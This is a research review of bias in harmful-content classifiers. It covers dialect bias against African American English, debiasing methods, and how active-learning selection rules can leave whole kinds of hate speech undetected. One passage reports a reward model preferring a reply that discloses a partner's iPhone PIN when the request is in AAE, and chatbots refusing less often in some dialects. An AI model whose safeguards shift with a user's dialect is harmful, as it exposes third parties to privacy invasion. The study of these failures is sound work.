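None of the three filters clearly flagged more harmless prompts and missed more harmful ones in the same dialect. But a classifier trained from a seed set collected by keyword could easily do both.

Suppose every African American English (AAE) post in a seed set contains a swear word or slur, and most are labeled harmful. The classifier learns to treat those words as signs of harm and gives "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.9. An AAE threat that contains none of those words and is phrased differently from the threats in the seed set might score only 0.2. No threshold can flag the threat without also flagging the harmless sentence.

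Error rates also differ between languages. Sabadin and colleagues found that the guard model PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic statements that resembled harmful ones and missed 15.9% of hateful Arabic statements that contained no slurs or swearing, both higher rates than in English. They note that most evidence of over-flagging comes from dialects of English, while most evidence of missed harm comes from languages with little training data.

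### Tests of newer models

Direct tests of guard models on English dialects are scarce. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that researchers generally test multilingual guards by language, not local variety. The closest evidence on African American English (AAE) concerns reclaimed slurs. The smaller of the two Qwen3Guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged 52% of harmless uses of slurs in a test set that includes affectionate uses of the n-word.

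There is more evidence on reward models, which learn from people's choices between replies and score a chatbot's possible replies during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on conversations in standard English and on the same conversations rewritten in AAE by fixed rules. On average, the models were four percentage points less accurate at picking the better reply in AAE. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred a refusal if the conversation was in standard English, but the reply that gave a PIN if it was in AAE.

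Such results may depend on how researchers produce the dialect text. All 17 models scored the standard English replies higher than the versions automatically rewritten in AAE. On pairs of texts written by people, only six models scored standard English higher on average. Mire and colleagues had to run this second test without a prompt, which may have affected the scores. Even so, the difference is a reason for caution about any test that uses machine-written dialect, including the one on image prompts.

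Chatbots' refusals can also change with dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two open chatbots refused less often when the instruction was in AAE or Singaporean English, and more often when the user said he was Black.

### Debiasing and relabelling

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tests two kinds of method for correcting a classifier when the dataset, here the Founta data, is already biased and no new labels are collected. One trains the classifier alongside a second model whose only input is the estimated dialect, to reduce the classifier's reliance on dialect. The other keeps only a third of the training data, chosen to leave out tweets that may be easy to classify for the wrong reasons.

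They also tried changing the labels. They took the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic and used GPT-3, a language model, to rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets, or about 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

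The table compares the main results. The last column uses tweets by authors who reported their race. It shows the difference between the share of African American authors' tweets that the classifier flagged and the share of white authors' tweets that it flagged.

| Method | False positive rate on AAE tweets | Gap between authors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 5.4 |
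| Training with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Keeping the hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Training with the dialect-only model made little difference. Keeping the hardest third reduced false positives on AAE tweets but hardly changed the gap between authors. Relabelling reduced both the most, and F1 fell by less than one point. That loss may be misleading, since the test set contains the same kinds of labelling errors as the training data.

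The automatic methods weight or select examples, but they cannot correct a wrong label. If annotators called a harmless AAE tweet toxic, a classifier trained to match their labels still learns from the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues warn against using their relabelling method in practice. GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE, and the model's rewrites could introduce toxic language or remove rudeness present in the original. The researchers recommend human translations and annotators who speak AAE or know it well.

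Relabelling also left much of the bias in place, lowering the correlation between AAE and toxic labels in the training data only from 0.41 to 0.35. Some of the remaining correlation may come from labels the method missed, and some from which tweets the dataset contains. When the team tried automatic debiasing on the Davidson data, the classifiers stopped working properly, which the team blamed on how the tweets had been collected. Relabelling could not fix the collection problem, because the dataset has no AAE tweets without a listed term.

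## How the rule for choosing new examples preserves or corrects the seed set

If every African American English tweet in a seed set contains a listed term, the team needs to add tweets without one rather than relabel the tweets it has. The selection rule determines whether later rounds add them. To fill a gap, the rule has to pick harmful items that the current classifier scores as harmless.

Suppose a pool of 100,000 documents contains 600 harmful ones of kind A, say hate speech against Muslims, and 400 of kind B, hate speech against Hindus. The seed set has 50 documents of kind A, 50 harmless ones and none of kind B. The first classifier scores most of kind A near 1 and kind B near 0, like harmless text. The team can label 100 more documents in each of ten rounds.

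| Selection rule | What it reads from the classifier | Can it reach kind B? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing | Yes, but it finds only about four documents |
| Reviewing high scorers | The score | Not while kind B scores near 0 |
| Uncertainty sampling | The score | Not while kind B scores near 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour search | Nothing for the search, but often the score for the final pick | Only if kind B resembles something already labelled |
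| Core-Set | Its internal representation of each document | Yes, if that representation sets kind B apart |
| Discriminative active learning | Its internal representation of each document | Yes, if that representation sets kind B apart |

### Random sampling

Random sampling ignores the classifier, so kind B's low scores make no difference. A thousand random picks contain six documents of kind A and four of kind B on average. The chance that they contain none of kind B is

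$$(1-0.004)^{1000}\approx 0.018$$

or about 2%. With only 200 random picks, the chance of missing kind B rises to about 45%. A team would be in that position if it picked 20 documents at random in each round and used another rule for the other 80. Mixing rules is a practical compromise, and OpenAI also combined random picks with picks based on scores. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one document of kind B, the team would need about 750 random picks.

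Random sampling is less likely to find smaller subgroups. If kind B had 40 documents instead of 400, a random sample of a thousand would include none of them about 67% of the time.

### Rules that read the score

The most direct way to use the score is to label the highest-scoring documents. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, call this relevance sampling. They warn that it tends to pick redundant examples and becomes less useful as the classifier improves, presumably because the classifier already gets the top-scoring documents right by then. In the example, most of the early labels would go to documents of kind A. Once those ran out, the rule would select the harmless documents that look most like them.

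Reviewing high-scoring documents can still correct a false association. If a classifier gives harmless football tweets high scores, annotators review them and mark them as harmless, and the next classifier trains on those labels. But the rule cannot fill a gap in the seed set, because the harmful documents that the classifier misses have low scores and are not sent for review.

Lewis and Gale proposed uncertainty sampling as an alternative. With two classes and a decision boundary at 0.5, the rule picks

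$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x\in U_t}\left|f_t(x)-0.5\right|$$

where $U_t$ is the pool of unlabelled documents in round $t$ and $f_t(x)$ is the score. Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below, to limit duplicates. Other versions measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(x)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),\qquad p=f_t(x)$$

Entropy peaks at 1 bit for a score of 0.5 and falls to about 0.14 bits for a score of 0.02 or 0.98. Hassan and Alikhani (2023) note in *D-CALM* that the common measures of uncertainty are equivalent when there are only two classes.

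Suppose that kind B scores about 0.02 and that 3,000 other documents, mostly harmless posts about Muslims, score between 0.3 and 0.7. The rule picks these borderline documents first and uses the whole budget of 1,000 labels on them, so nobody labels anything of kind B. The scores change from round to round, but the new labels all concern the difference between kind A and harmless text that resembles it, so they are unlikely to raise the classifier's scores for kind B.

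Hassan and Alikhani describe such a classifier as "confidently wrong". It can make the same mistake with harmless documents. A harmless African American English tweet with a score of 0.95 is almost as far from the boundary as a hateful post with a score of 0.02. Uncertainty sampling would skip both, but a review of high-scoring documents would find the tweet.

Uncertainty sampling can still be a good way to find harmful examples in general. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) started from 20 examples found with keywords and got better F1 scores with uncertainty sampling than with random sampling. The method also moved the labelled set towards an even split between abusive and harmless posts. However, at least 5% of the posts in their pools were abusive, and they did not measure which kinds of abuse the classifier missed. That measurement matters because a labelled set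 can be half harmful and still contain only kind A.

Silcock and Löwe tested three rules that use the classifier's predictions in more elaborate ways. BALD runs the classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off and picks the documents on which the predictions disagree most. BADGE picks a varied batch but favours documents with uncertain predictions. Contrastive active learning picks documents whose predictions differ most from those for similar labelled documents, so it could pick a document of kind B that scores 0.02 but resembles seeds of kind A that score 0.9.

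### Nearest-neighbour search

A selection rule can use distances between embeddings instead of scores. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a document, and similar documents tend to have similar embeddings. The seed set doesn't affect the distances if a separate model produces the embeddings, but it does if the classifier produces them, because the classifier was trained on the seed set.

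Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) describe a method called SEALS in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*. SEALS uses embeddings from a separate model to find the nearest neighbours of the items labelled so far, then applies another rule, such as uncertainty sampling, to choose only from those neighbours. They designed it to reduce computation on pools of up to 10 billion images.

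With 100 neighbours for each of the 100 seeds, SEALS would have at most 10,000 candidate documents at the start of the example. Some could be of kind B, because the harmless seeds have neighbours too. But uncertainty sampling would still not select them as long as there were enough borderline candidates to fill the batch.

The search spreads from neighbour to neighbour as people label more items, so it can get from kind A to kind B if a chain of similar documents connects them. Coleman and colleagues found that SEALS did better on concepts whose examples formed large connected groups. For example, it did well on monster trucks but worse on the colour electric blue, whose examples were more scattered.

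Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, argue that SEALS soon stops exploring because newly labelled items change only a small part of the candidate pool. Their method builds a new pool in each round by choosing ten varied labelled examples from each class, called anchors, and collecting the 50 nearest neighbours of each. With two classes, the pool has at most 1,000 documents, so uncertainty sampling may select some that it would never reach in the full pool. But if every harmful anchor is of kind A, a document of kind B can enter only if it resembles kind A or one of the harmless anchors.

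### Covering the pool

Core-Set ignores the score and tries to leave no document far from a labelled one. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a simple version that repeatedly picks

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in U_t}\;\min_{z\in L_t} d(x,z)$$

which is the document farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. Here $d$ is the distance between the classifier's own embeddings, and each pick counts as labelled when the rule makes the next one.

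Sener and Savarese also proved that, under certain assumptions, there is a limit on how much worse the classifier can do on the whole pool than on the labelled data. The limit depends on the largest distance between any document and its nearest labelled neighbour. A new label lowers the limit only if it reduces that distance, so labelling another document of kind A right next to a seed does not lower it.

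Core-Set should select documents of kind B if their embeddings are far from those of all labelled documents, but they may not be. The first classifier was trained to separate only kind A from harmless text, so it may embed kind B documents close to the harmless seeds.

Most of the pool is harmless, so most documents far from any labelled one are probably harmless too. Coleman and colleagues tried the simple version of Core-Set on rare visual concepts, and it never beat random sampling. Sener and Savarese's more elaborate version can ignore up to one unlabelled document in 10,000 as an outlier. In the example, that would be ten documents, enough to leave out a very small subgroup.

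### Picking what least resembles the labelled set

Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, train a second model, the discriminator, to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones. The rule picks

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in U_t} P(\text{unlabelled}\mid \Psi(x))$$

where $\Psi(x)$ is the classifier's embedding of document $x$. If the discriminator can easily tell that a document comes from the unlabelled pool, the labelled set probably contains little like it.

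The rule splits each batch into 10 to 20 smaller ones to avoid picking many similar documents. After each small batch, it retrains the discriminator with the new picks treated as labelled. Annotators don't have to label anything until the whole batch is chosen, because the discriminator doesn't use their judgments of harm.

In the example, an ideal discriminator that could distinguish only the three groups would give these probabilities in the first round:

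| Group | Unlabelled | Labelled | Probability of being unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 600 | 50 | 0.923 |
| Harmless | 99,000 | 50 | 0.9995 |
| Kind B | 400 | 0 | 1 |

The rule picks kind B first and kind A last, the reverse of a review of high scorers. But after one pick from kind B, its probability falls to 399/400, or 0.9975, and the harmless documents rank above it. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz expect the rule to even out the ratio of labelled to unlabelled documents across the pool. By that reasoning, 1,000 picks would include about four of kind B, no more than random sampling would.

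Real discriminators evidently behave differently, since Silcock and Löwe found that on a hate speech dataset the rule picked far more of the missing kinds than this. It is unclear from their experiments why the rule did so much better than Core-Set, which also ignores the scores. Like Core-Set, the rule depends on embeddings from a classifier that was first trained on the seed set. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz report much worse results when they used the raw input instead of the embeddings.

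### Spreading labels over clusters

Hassan and Alikhani's method, D-CALM, divides the pool into clusters of similar documents, using embeddings from a separate model. It then gives each cluster a share of the next batch in proportion to the classifier's error rate there:

$$n_i=N\,\frac{1-A_i}{\sum_j (1-A_j)}$$

Here $N$ is the batch size and $A_i$ is the classifier's accuracy in cluster $i$. Within each cluster, the method takes the most uncertain document from each of several smaller clusters, so that the picks do not all come from one part of the cluster.

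The team has to measure accuracy on a separate labelled set, and if that set has no documents of kind B, the team cannot see that the classifier misses them. Accuracy can also hide the problem when harm is rare. Suppose one cluster contains all 400 documents of kind B and 9,600 harmless ones. A classifier that calls them all harmless is still 96% accurate there. A cluster of borderline posts where it is 80% accurate would get five times as many labels. Hassan and Alikhani note that a team can use the false negative rate instead of the error rate, which would direct more labels to kind B.

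### The missed cluster

Researchers call it the missed cluster effect when active learning overlooks a whole group of examples. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning* (2011), gives a simple case in which the effect never goes away. The data lie on a line in four groups, and the classifier is a single cut-off, with everything to its right classed as positive. If positive means harmful, the groups look like this:

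| Group, from left to right | Share of data | True label | Errors with the cut-off that active learning finds | Errors with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | Harmless | None | None |
| Inner left | 5% | Harmful | All | None |
| Inner right | 5% | Half harmless, half harmful | None | Half |
| Far right | 45% | Harmful | None | None |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

A random seed set of five documents has about a 59% chance of coming entirely from the two large groups. If it does, the first cut-off falls between those groups, among the inner-right documents. Uncertainty sampling then picks only from the inner-right group and finds the perfect cut-off for it. It never picks from the inner-left group, because the classifier labels those documents harmless with high confidence. Dasgupta points out that the error would stay at 5% even with infinitely many labels.

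In this example the seeds are random and miss the inner-left group by bad luck, but a keyword search can exclude a group every time. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in realistic data, where documents differ in many ways and a group can more easily go unnoticed.

In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (2009), Tomanek, Laws and colleagues attribute the effect to a lack of exploration. Uncertainty sampling refines the classifier's existing boundary, so any exploration has to come from the seed set. Silcock and Löwe report that Attenberg and Provost (2011) observed the effect within a rare target class.

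These studies used simpler models than today's language models, whose embeddings may separate the missing groups before anyone labels them. Lesci and Vlachos still consider the effect especially relevant to large pretrained models, which can memorise their training data. Silcock and Löwe found the effect in a fine-tuned language model on one of their two datasets.

Dasgupta describes a remedy in which the team keeps every classifier that fits the labels so far, instead of only the best one, and labels any document on which two of them disagree. On the line, every cut-off between the two large groups fits the seeds. Some of those cut-offs classify the inner-left group as harmful and others as harmless, so the team would label documents from that group. The method is hard to apply to large neural networks because they can fit almost any set of labels. For nearly every document, some two networks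 that fit the existing labels would disagree, so the team would have to label most of the pool.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct the selection bias by weighting labelled examples inversely to their chance of being picked. An example that had a 1% chance counts 100 times as much as one that was certain to be picked. The rule can then favour some documents while the weighted sample still represents the whole pool, as long as every document has some chance of selection. Uncertainty sampling in its usual form gives documents far from the decision boundary no chance, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

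### When the gap closes by itself

Uncertainty sampling can also find a missed cluster by accident. Tomanek and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the names of cancers and the rarer names of people, starting from 20 sentences that contained neither. Until more than 4,000 words of text had been labelled, it learned the cancer terms but missed people's names. Then it began to label a few people's names as cancer terms with low confidence, so uncertainty sampling picked them and annotators corrected the labels. These corrections made the classifier less confident about other names, so the rule picked more of them, and performance on people's names rose steeply. If a team had stopped labelling before this point, its classifier would have recognised cancers reasonably well but no people's names.

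This recovery is more likely when the missing kind of content shares vocabulary with the kind in the seed set. If hate speech against Hindus uses the same calls for expulsion as hate speech against Muslims, the classifier may score some of it 0.4 instead of 0.02, which puts it among the borderline documents. Recovery is less likely when the missing kind is very rare, because there are fewer documents the rule could pick by mistake.

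Selecting larger units of text can also bring in a kind of example that the seed set lacks, because it may appear alongside a kind the classifier already knows. Tomanek and colleagues tested a version of the selection rule that picked whole sentences instead of single words. In a biomedical collection, 26% of the sentences that contained the common kind of term also contained the rare one, and the missed cluster effect largely disappeared. The effect persisted in a collection built so that no sentence contained both. A moderation team might get a similar benefit by labelling whole conversations instead of single messages, if people who abuse one group often abuse others in the same thread.

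A team can use random picks to start the process deliberately. One labelled document of kind B can be enough, even if the classifier can't yet recognise the whole kind, as long as it raises the scores of similar documents enough for uncertainty sampling to pick them. Finding one early helps more because it can influence all the later batches. A team with 200 random picks would probably do better to use them in the first two rounds than to spread them over ten, although the picks have about a 45% chance of missing kind B either way.

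Lesci and Vlachos warn that a loop that starts with only one cluster of a rare class can use up its budget before it finds another.

### Why a small share of seeds can still matter

If a team starts with $k_0$ seeds and adds $b$ examples in each of $T$ rounds, the seeds' share of the final data is

$$\frac{k_0}{k_0+Tb}$$

With 100 seeds and batches of 100, the seeds' share of the training data falls to 9% after ten rounds and 1% after 99. This can weaken a false association learned from the seeds if the later batches contain the harmless examples that the seed set lacked.

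It does much less to correct a gap in the seeds. In the example, when uncertainty sampling misses kind B, the seeds make up only 9% of the final data, but the other 1,000 documents (91%) contain no kind B either. Uncertainty sampling selected those documents because a classifier first trained on the seeds placed them near its boundary.

A more useful figure is the share of the data that later rounds added without any influence from the classifier. If a fraction $r$ of each batch is random, that share is

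$$\frac{rTb}{k_0+Tb}$$

When 20% of each round's examples are chosen at random ($r=0.2$), random examples make up 18% of the labelled data after ten rounds, and their share approaches 20% as the loop continues. With uncertainty sampling alone, their share stays at zero. In Dasgupta's example, the seeds' share of the data shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, but the error remains at 5%.

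## Experiments on whether a biased seed set can be corrected

The evidence for lock-in in the previous section comes from invented pools and mostly from models older than today's language models. In the most direct test, Silcock and Löwe deliberately left known subgroups out of a seed set, used different selection rules to choose the next thousand documents to label, and measured how much of the missing content the final classifier caught. Almost every rule filled the gap on news articles, but on hate speech most did no better than random sampling, and uncertainty sampling did much worse.

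### Seeds about one religion

The hate speech task used a corpus of 39,565 social media comments with ratings from several annotators. The target class was hate speech against a religious group, defined as comments whose average hate score passed a set level and which every annotator agreed targeted a religion. These comments made up 1.34% of the training data.

The seed set had 50 hateful comments about Muslims and 50 random comments from outside the target class. The pool still contained 240 hateful comments about other religions. The researchers used each of nine selection rules to pick 100 comments per round for ten rounds. In each round, they retrained DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, on all the labels so far. They repeated every experiment 25 times.

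In the news task, the target class was world news and sport, reduced to 1% of the articles. The seed set contained world news but no sport.

The table shows average results after the last round. Least-confidence sampling is the usual form of uncertainty sampling. The two balanced variants of discriminative active learning split the pool into comments the classifier predicts are hateful and those it predicts are harmless. Variant 1 takes half of each batch from each part, while variant 2 cuts the larger part to the size of the smaller before picking the batch.

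| Selection rule | Recall, other religions | Recall, Muslims | F1, hate speech | Recall, sport | F1, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
| BADGE | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
| Contrastive | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
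| Discriminative | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Discriminative, balanced 1 | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Discriminative, balanced 2 | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.72 |

The test set had 63 hateful comments about religions other than Islam. On average, the classifier caught about one of them with least-confidence sampling, 11 with random sampling and 35 with discriminative active learning.

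### Was the seed set to blame?

Uncertainty sampling did select some of the missing kind of hate speech in this experiment, unlike in the invented example in the previous section. Least-confidence sampling picked 69 comments from the target class, of which 39%, or about 27, were about the missing religions. A thousand random picks would include only about eight such comments. But the classifier trained on the random picks caught far more hate speech against those religions, so a shortage of labelled examples can't be the only reason the least-confidence classifier did worse.

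As a control, Silcock and Löwe also ran every rule from seeds drawn from all the religions. With those seeds, the classifier trained using least-confidence sampling caught 5% of the target class, about the same as the 6% it caught with seeds about Muslims only. The rule therefore worked badly on this task with both sets of seeds. One possible reason is that most borderline comments are harmless ones that look hateful, and a classifier trained on many of them may learn to flag very little.

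The biased seeds still skewed what least-confidence sampling picked. Comments about the missing religions made up 64% of the target class left in the pool but only 39% of the target-class comments picked. Silcock and Löwe attribute this to the missed cluster effect described in the previous section.

The harm from a biased seed set is clearer with random sampling. Overall recall was 35% with seeds from all religions and 31% with seeds about Muslims only. That drop is small, but the classifier that started with seeds about Muslims only caught 49% of hate speech against Muslims and 17% of the rest.

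With discriminative active learning, overall recall was 55% with the mixed seeds and 54% with the biased ones. Of the 101 target-class comments selected, 94 were about the religions missing from the biased seeds. That fits a method that selects documents unlike those already labelled, since the seed set already had plenty of hate speech against Muslims.

### Why F1 missed the difference

F1 can be written as

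$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{harmful items caught}}{\text{items flagged}+\text{harmful items}}$$

The formula doesn't distinguish one harmful item from another, and false alarms add to the number of flagged items. Consider two imaginary classifiers on this test set, which has 110 hateful comments in all:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 300 | 635 |
| Caught, about Muslims (of 47) | 33 | 25 |
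| Caught, about other religions (of 63) | 0 | 35 |
| Precision | 11% | 9.4% |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The second is close to the average result for discriminative active learning. The first misses every hateful comment about the other religions, but fewer false alarms offset its extra misses.

The false alarms kept the gap on the missing religions from showing in F1. F1 often hides a missed subgroup because the subgroup is small, but these religions made up 57% of the target class in the test set.

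The worst rule, least-confidence sampling, had an F1 of only 0.06. But the F1 scores of random sampling, BADGE and the second balanced variant were not significantly below the best score of 0.18, even though these rules caught only 10–17% of hate speech against the missing religions. F1 on the news task would have been an even worse guide, because least-confidence sampling scored highest there.

### Limits of the test

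Precision stayed below 0.2 for every rule, so none of these hate speech classifiers would be usable. For discriminative active learning, the recall and F1 imply a precision of about 0.09, or roughly ten false alarms for every correct flag. Some of these false alarms may be due to the labels. If one annotator disagreed that a hateful comment targeted a religion, the comment fell outside the target class, and flagging it counted as an error.

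The subgroups were also small. Besides the 47 comments about Muslims, the test set had 26 about Jews, 19 about Christians and 18 about all other groups, including three about Hindus and one about Mormons. The result for the missing religions therefore mostly reflects hate speech against Jews and Christians. Discriminative active learning's recall on the religion where it did worst in each run averaged only 17%, but that figure is very rough because a subgroup could have as few as one test comment.

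A real keyword search would probably not produce seeds about just one religion, so the experiment may overstate the usual bias. It also covers only English, two datasets and one labelling budget. The researchers used the test sets to choose the number of training passes, but they did so with random sampling alone, which should not favour any of the other rules.

DistilRoBERTa has 82 million parameters, less than a seventh the size of the smallest guard model in Sabadin and colleagues' comparison. A larger model might do better on the missing religions.

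### Earlier studies of text classifiers

Several earlier studies were more reassuring. In *Active Learning for BERT* (2020), Ein-Dor and colleagues tested active learning with BERT, an early pretrained language model. Silcock and Löwe report that active learning improved recall most in that study when the seeds came from a keyword query. Moderation teams typically start this way, and the result suggests that later rounds can make up for a narrow search.

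But Ein-Dor and colleagues measured recall on the target class as a whole, so a rise in recall could mean that the classifier found kinds of content the query missed, or only that it found more of the kind the query caught. Their target classes were also at least several times as common as Silcock and Löwe's.

Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) tested the effect of the seeds in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight datasets of news, reviews and other texts, mostly with FastText.zip, a small, fast neural classifier. Starting from different random seed sets, uncertainty sampling produced labelled sets that shared 43–80% of their examples, depending on the dataset. Repeated runs from the same seed set shared 44–81%, and chance alone would give less than 4%. The choice of seeds therefore had almost no effect on which examples uncertainty sampling picked.

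Naive Bayes, an older type of classifier, was much more sensitive to the choice of seeds. On one set of restaurant and business reviews, its labelled sets had only 16% in common when the seeds differed. Prabhu and colleagues concluded that the sampling biases known from traditional models do not seem to carry over to deep models.

However, their experiments could not have revealed a missing subgroup, because all the seed sets were random draws from the same data and none had a systematic gap. The classes within each dataset were equal in size, and even the smallest made up about 7% of its dataset. The team checked whether the rule picked evenly from these classes, but not what it picked within them. High overlap between runs does not rule out a missing subgroup, because the overlap would be just as high if every run missed the same one. The researchers also noted that they did not consider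 cases where new kinds of data appear over time.

Kirk and colleagues used data closer to content moderation, drawing on the Wikipedia comments and the Founta tweets for pools of 20,000 items, of which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. They also used DistilRoBERTa and relied mainly on least-confidence sampling, yet their results were very good. On the Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, active learning reached an F1 of 0.855 with at most 2,000 labels, while training on all 20,000 comments gave 0.807.

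Kirk and colleagues chose their 20 seeds with a list of 652 keywords because random seeds often failed. With 20 random seeds, a third of the runs failed when 10% of the data was abusive, and all of them failed when 5% was. Their keyword rule flagged a comment as likely abusive if more than 5% of its words were on the list. It missed 72% of the abusive Wikipedia comments and 43% of the abusive tweets.

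Those figures allow a rough check on lock-in. The F1 of 0.855 is an average over the abusive and harmless classes, and neither score can exceed 1, so F1 on the abusive class must be at least 0.71. Even with perfect precision, an F1 that high requires a recall of at least 55%. The keyword rule caught only 28% of abusive Wikipedia comments, so the final classifier learned to recognise a good deal of abuse that the rule would have missed.

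This is evidence that a classifier can learn to detect abuse that its keyword rule misses, but the missed abuse was easy to detect. The rule could miss a long comment because it contained only one listed word, even though that word also appeared in the seeds. Most of the abuse in both datasets is also openly worded, so polite hate speech against a group absent from the seeds would be a harder test.

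Hassan and Alikhani counted how many examples their selection rules picked for each group. CONAN, one of their eight datasets, has about 5,000 examples of hate speech labelled by target, such as Jews, migrants or disabled people. After one round of 50 labels, ordinary uncertainty sampling had picked more than 25 examples about Jews and fewer than five about people of colour, on average over three runs. Their method, D-CALM, which spreads labels over clusters, picked roughly twice as many examples about people of colour. It also picked roughly twice as many about disabled people as random sampling did, and errors on both groups fell.

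These results support the worry about uncertainty sampling, but the task was different. Every text in CONAN is hate speech, and the classifier had to identify the targeted group. It could confuse one target group with another, but it could not label a whole subgroup harmless, because there was no harmless class. D-CALM also needed about 500 labelled examples to estimate error rates on this dataset, more than the 100–300 labels used to compare the selection rules. A team that could collect 500 representative examples of a rare kind of harm would probably do better to train on them than to use them for estimating error rates.

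### Pretrained models and mismatched birds

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found that uncertainty sampling can correct a false association. Their main experiment used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds edited onto backgrounds of water or land. The birds appeared on the matching background in 95% of training images but only half of test images, so a classifier could do well in training by using the background alone.

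With pretrained models, uncertainty sampling picked far more of the mismatched pictures than random sampling would. It raised accuracy over random sampling by 11 percentage points overall and by 25 points on mismatched pictures, and matched random sampling's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels. Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling brought no benefit or made results worse.

This study measured accuracy separately on matched and mismatched pictures, so it could have detected a neglected group. The mismatched pictures were also rare. About 23% of the training pictures showed waterbirds, and about 1.2% showed waterbirds on land, which is close to the prevalence in Silcock and Löwe's experiments.

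Tamkin and colleagues think pretrained models succeed because their embeddings already separate the features that matter. They trained a simple linear classifier on the embeddings to recognise both bird and background, and it worked much better when the embeddings came from pretrained models. If a model separates bird from background, a picture of a waterbird on land provides conflicting evidence and can get a borderline score, which leads uncertainty sampling to pick it.

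Uncertainty sampling's advantage over random sampling grew as mismatched pictures became scarcer, down to 5% of the data. But the team always kept some of these pictures, whereas Silcock and Löwe removed some religions from their seeds entirely. Uncertainty sampling also did no better than random sampling, or did worse, on tissue slides and satellite photographs, which were unlike the images used in pretraining.

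The gains on text were smaller. When the task was to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, uncertainty sampling with the language model RoBERTa-Large picked more reviews from rare product categories, although the model was never given the category. Accuracy rose by one percentage point on average and by 2.5 points for the tenth of reviewers whose ratings the model predicted least accurately.

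Pretraining on more data might help, but the evidence is limited. On wildlife photographs, two models pretrained on a larger dataset beat random sampling, while a model pretrained on a smaller one did not. Using a larger model with the same pretraining data made no visible difference.

### Evidence from legal document review

Lawyers have faced a version of this problem for decades. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find nearly all the documents in a large collection that are relevant to a request, and missing one kind of document can do real damage.

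Lawyers can easily overestimate how many of the relevant documents a keyword search has found. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found about 20%. About 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results gave little sign of how much was missing.

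Cormack and Grossman recommend continuous active learning, a repeated review of the highest-scoring documents. Their version can start from one relevant document:

1. The program adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as irrelevant.
2. It trains a classifier, removes those random documents, and ranks the collection by score.
3. A person labels the highest-scoring documents, starting with one and increasing the batch by about a tenth each round.
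4. The program adds the new labels and repeats the process until the reviewer has found enough relevant documents.

Cormack and Grossman's earlier *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols* compared random training documents with ones found by keyword search or active learning on eight review tasks. Continuous active learning that began with a simple search generally did best. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, US magistrate judge Andrew Peck wrote that with this method "the contents of the seed set is much less significant", as ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, reported.

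A review could reach high overall recall and still miss a category. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, simulated reviews of topics with several facets, or identifiable categories of relevant information. Continuous active learning reached high recall on each facet as well as overall.

This seems to contradict the previous section, where a review of high scorers never reached the missing kind of hate speech. The difference is probably how long the review goes on. After labelling the obvious documents, the reviewer moves down the ranking, where a relevant document that scores 0.02 can still rank above thousands that score 0.01. Once the reviewer labels it, similar documents move up.

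Correcting a biased seed set this way takes many labels. On four topics, an earlier version of the method needed between 6,000 and 11,000 reviewed documents to find 75% of the relevant ones. In Silcock and Löwe's hate speech data, 11,000 labels would be ten times their actual budget and would cover about a third of the training comments.

The goal also differs, because a classifier for a fixed collection is no longer needed once reviewers have found the documents, while a safety classifier has to recognise harm in future messages.

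### What best explains the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured.

| Study | What the seeds lacked | Measure | Could it reveal a missed kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silcock and Löwe | All religions but one, or all sport | Recall on the missing groups | Yes |
| Ein-Dor and colleagues | Whatever the keyword query missed | Recall on the whole class | No |
| Prabhu and colleagues | Nothing systematic | Class balance and overlap between runs | No |
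| Kirk and colleagues | Abuse with few listed words | Overall F1 | Only indirectly |
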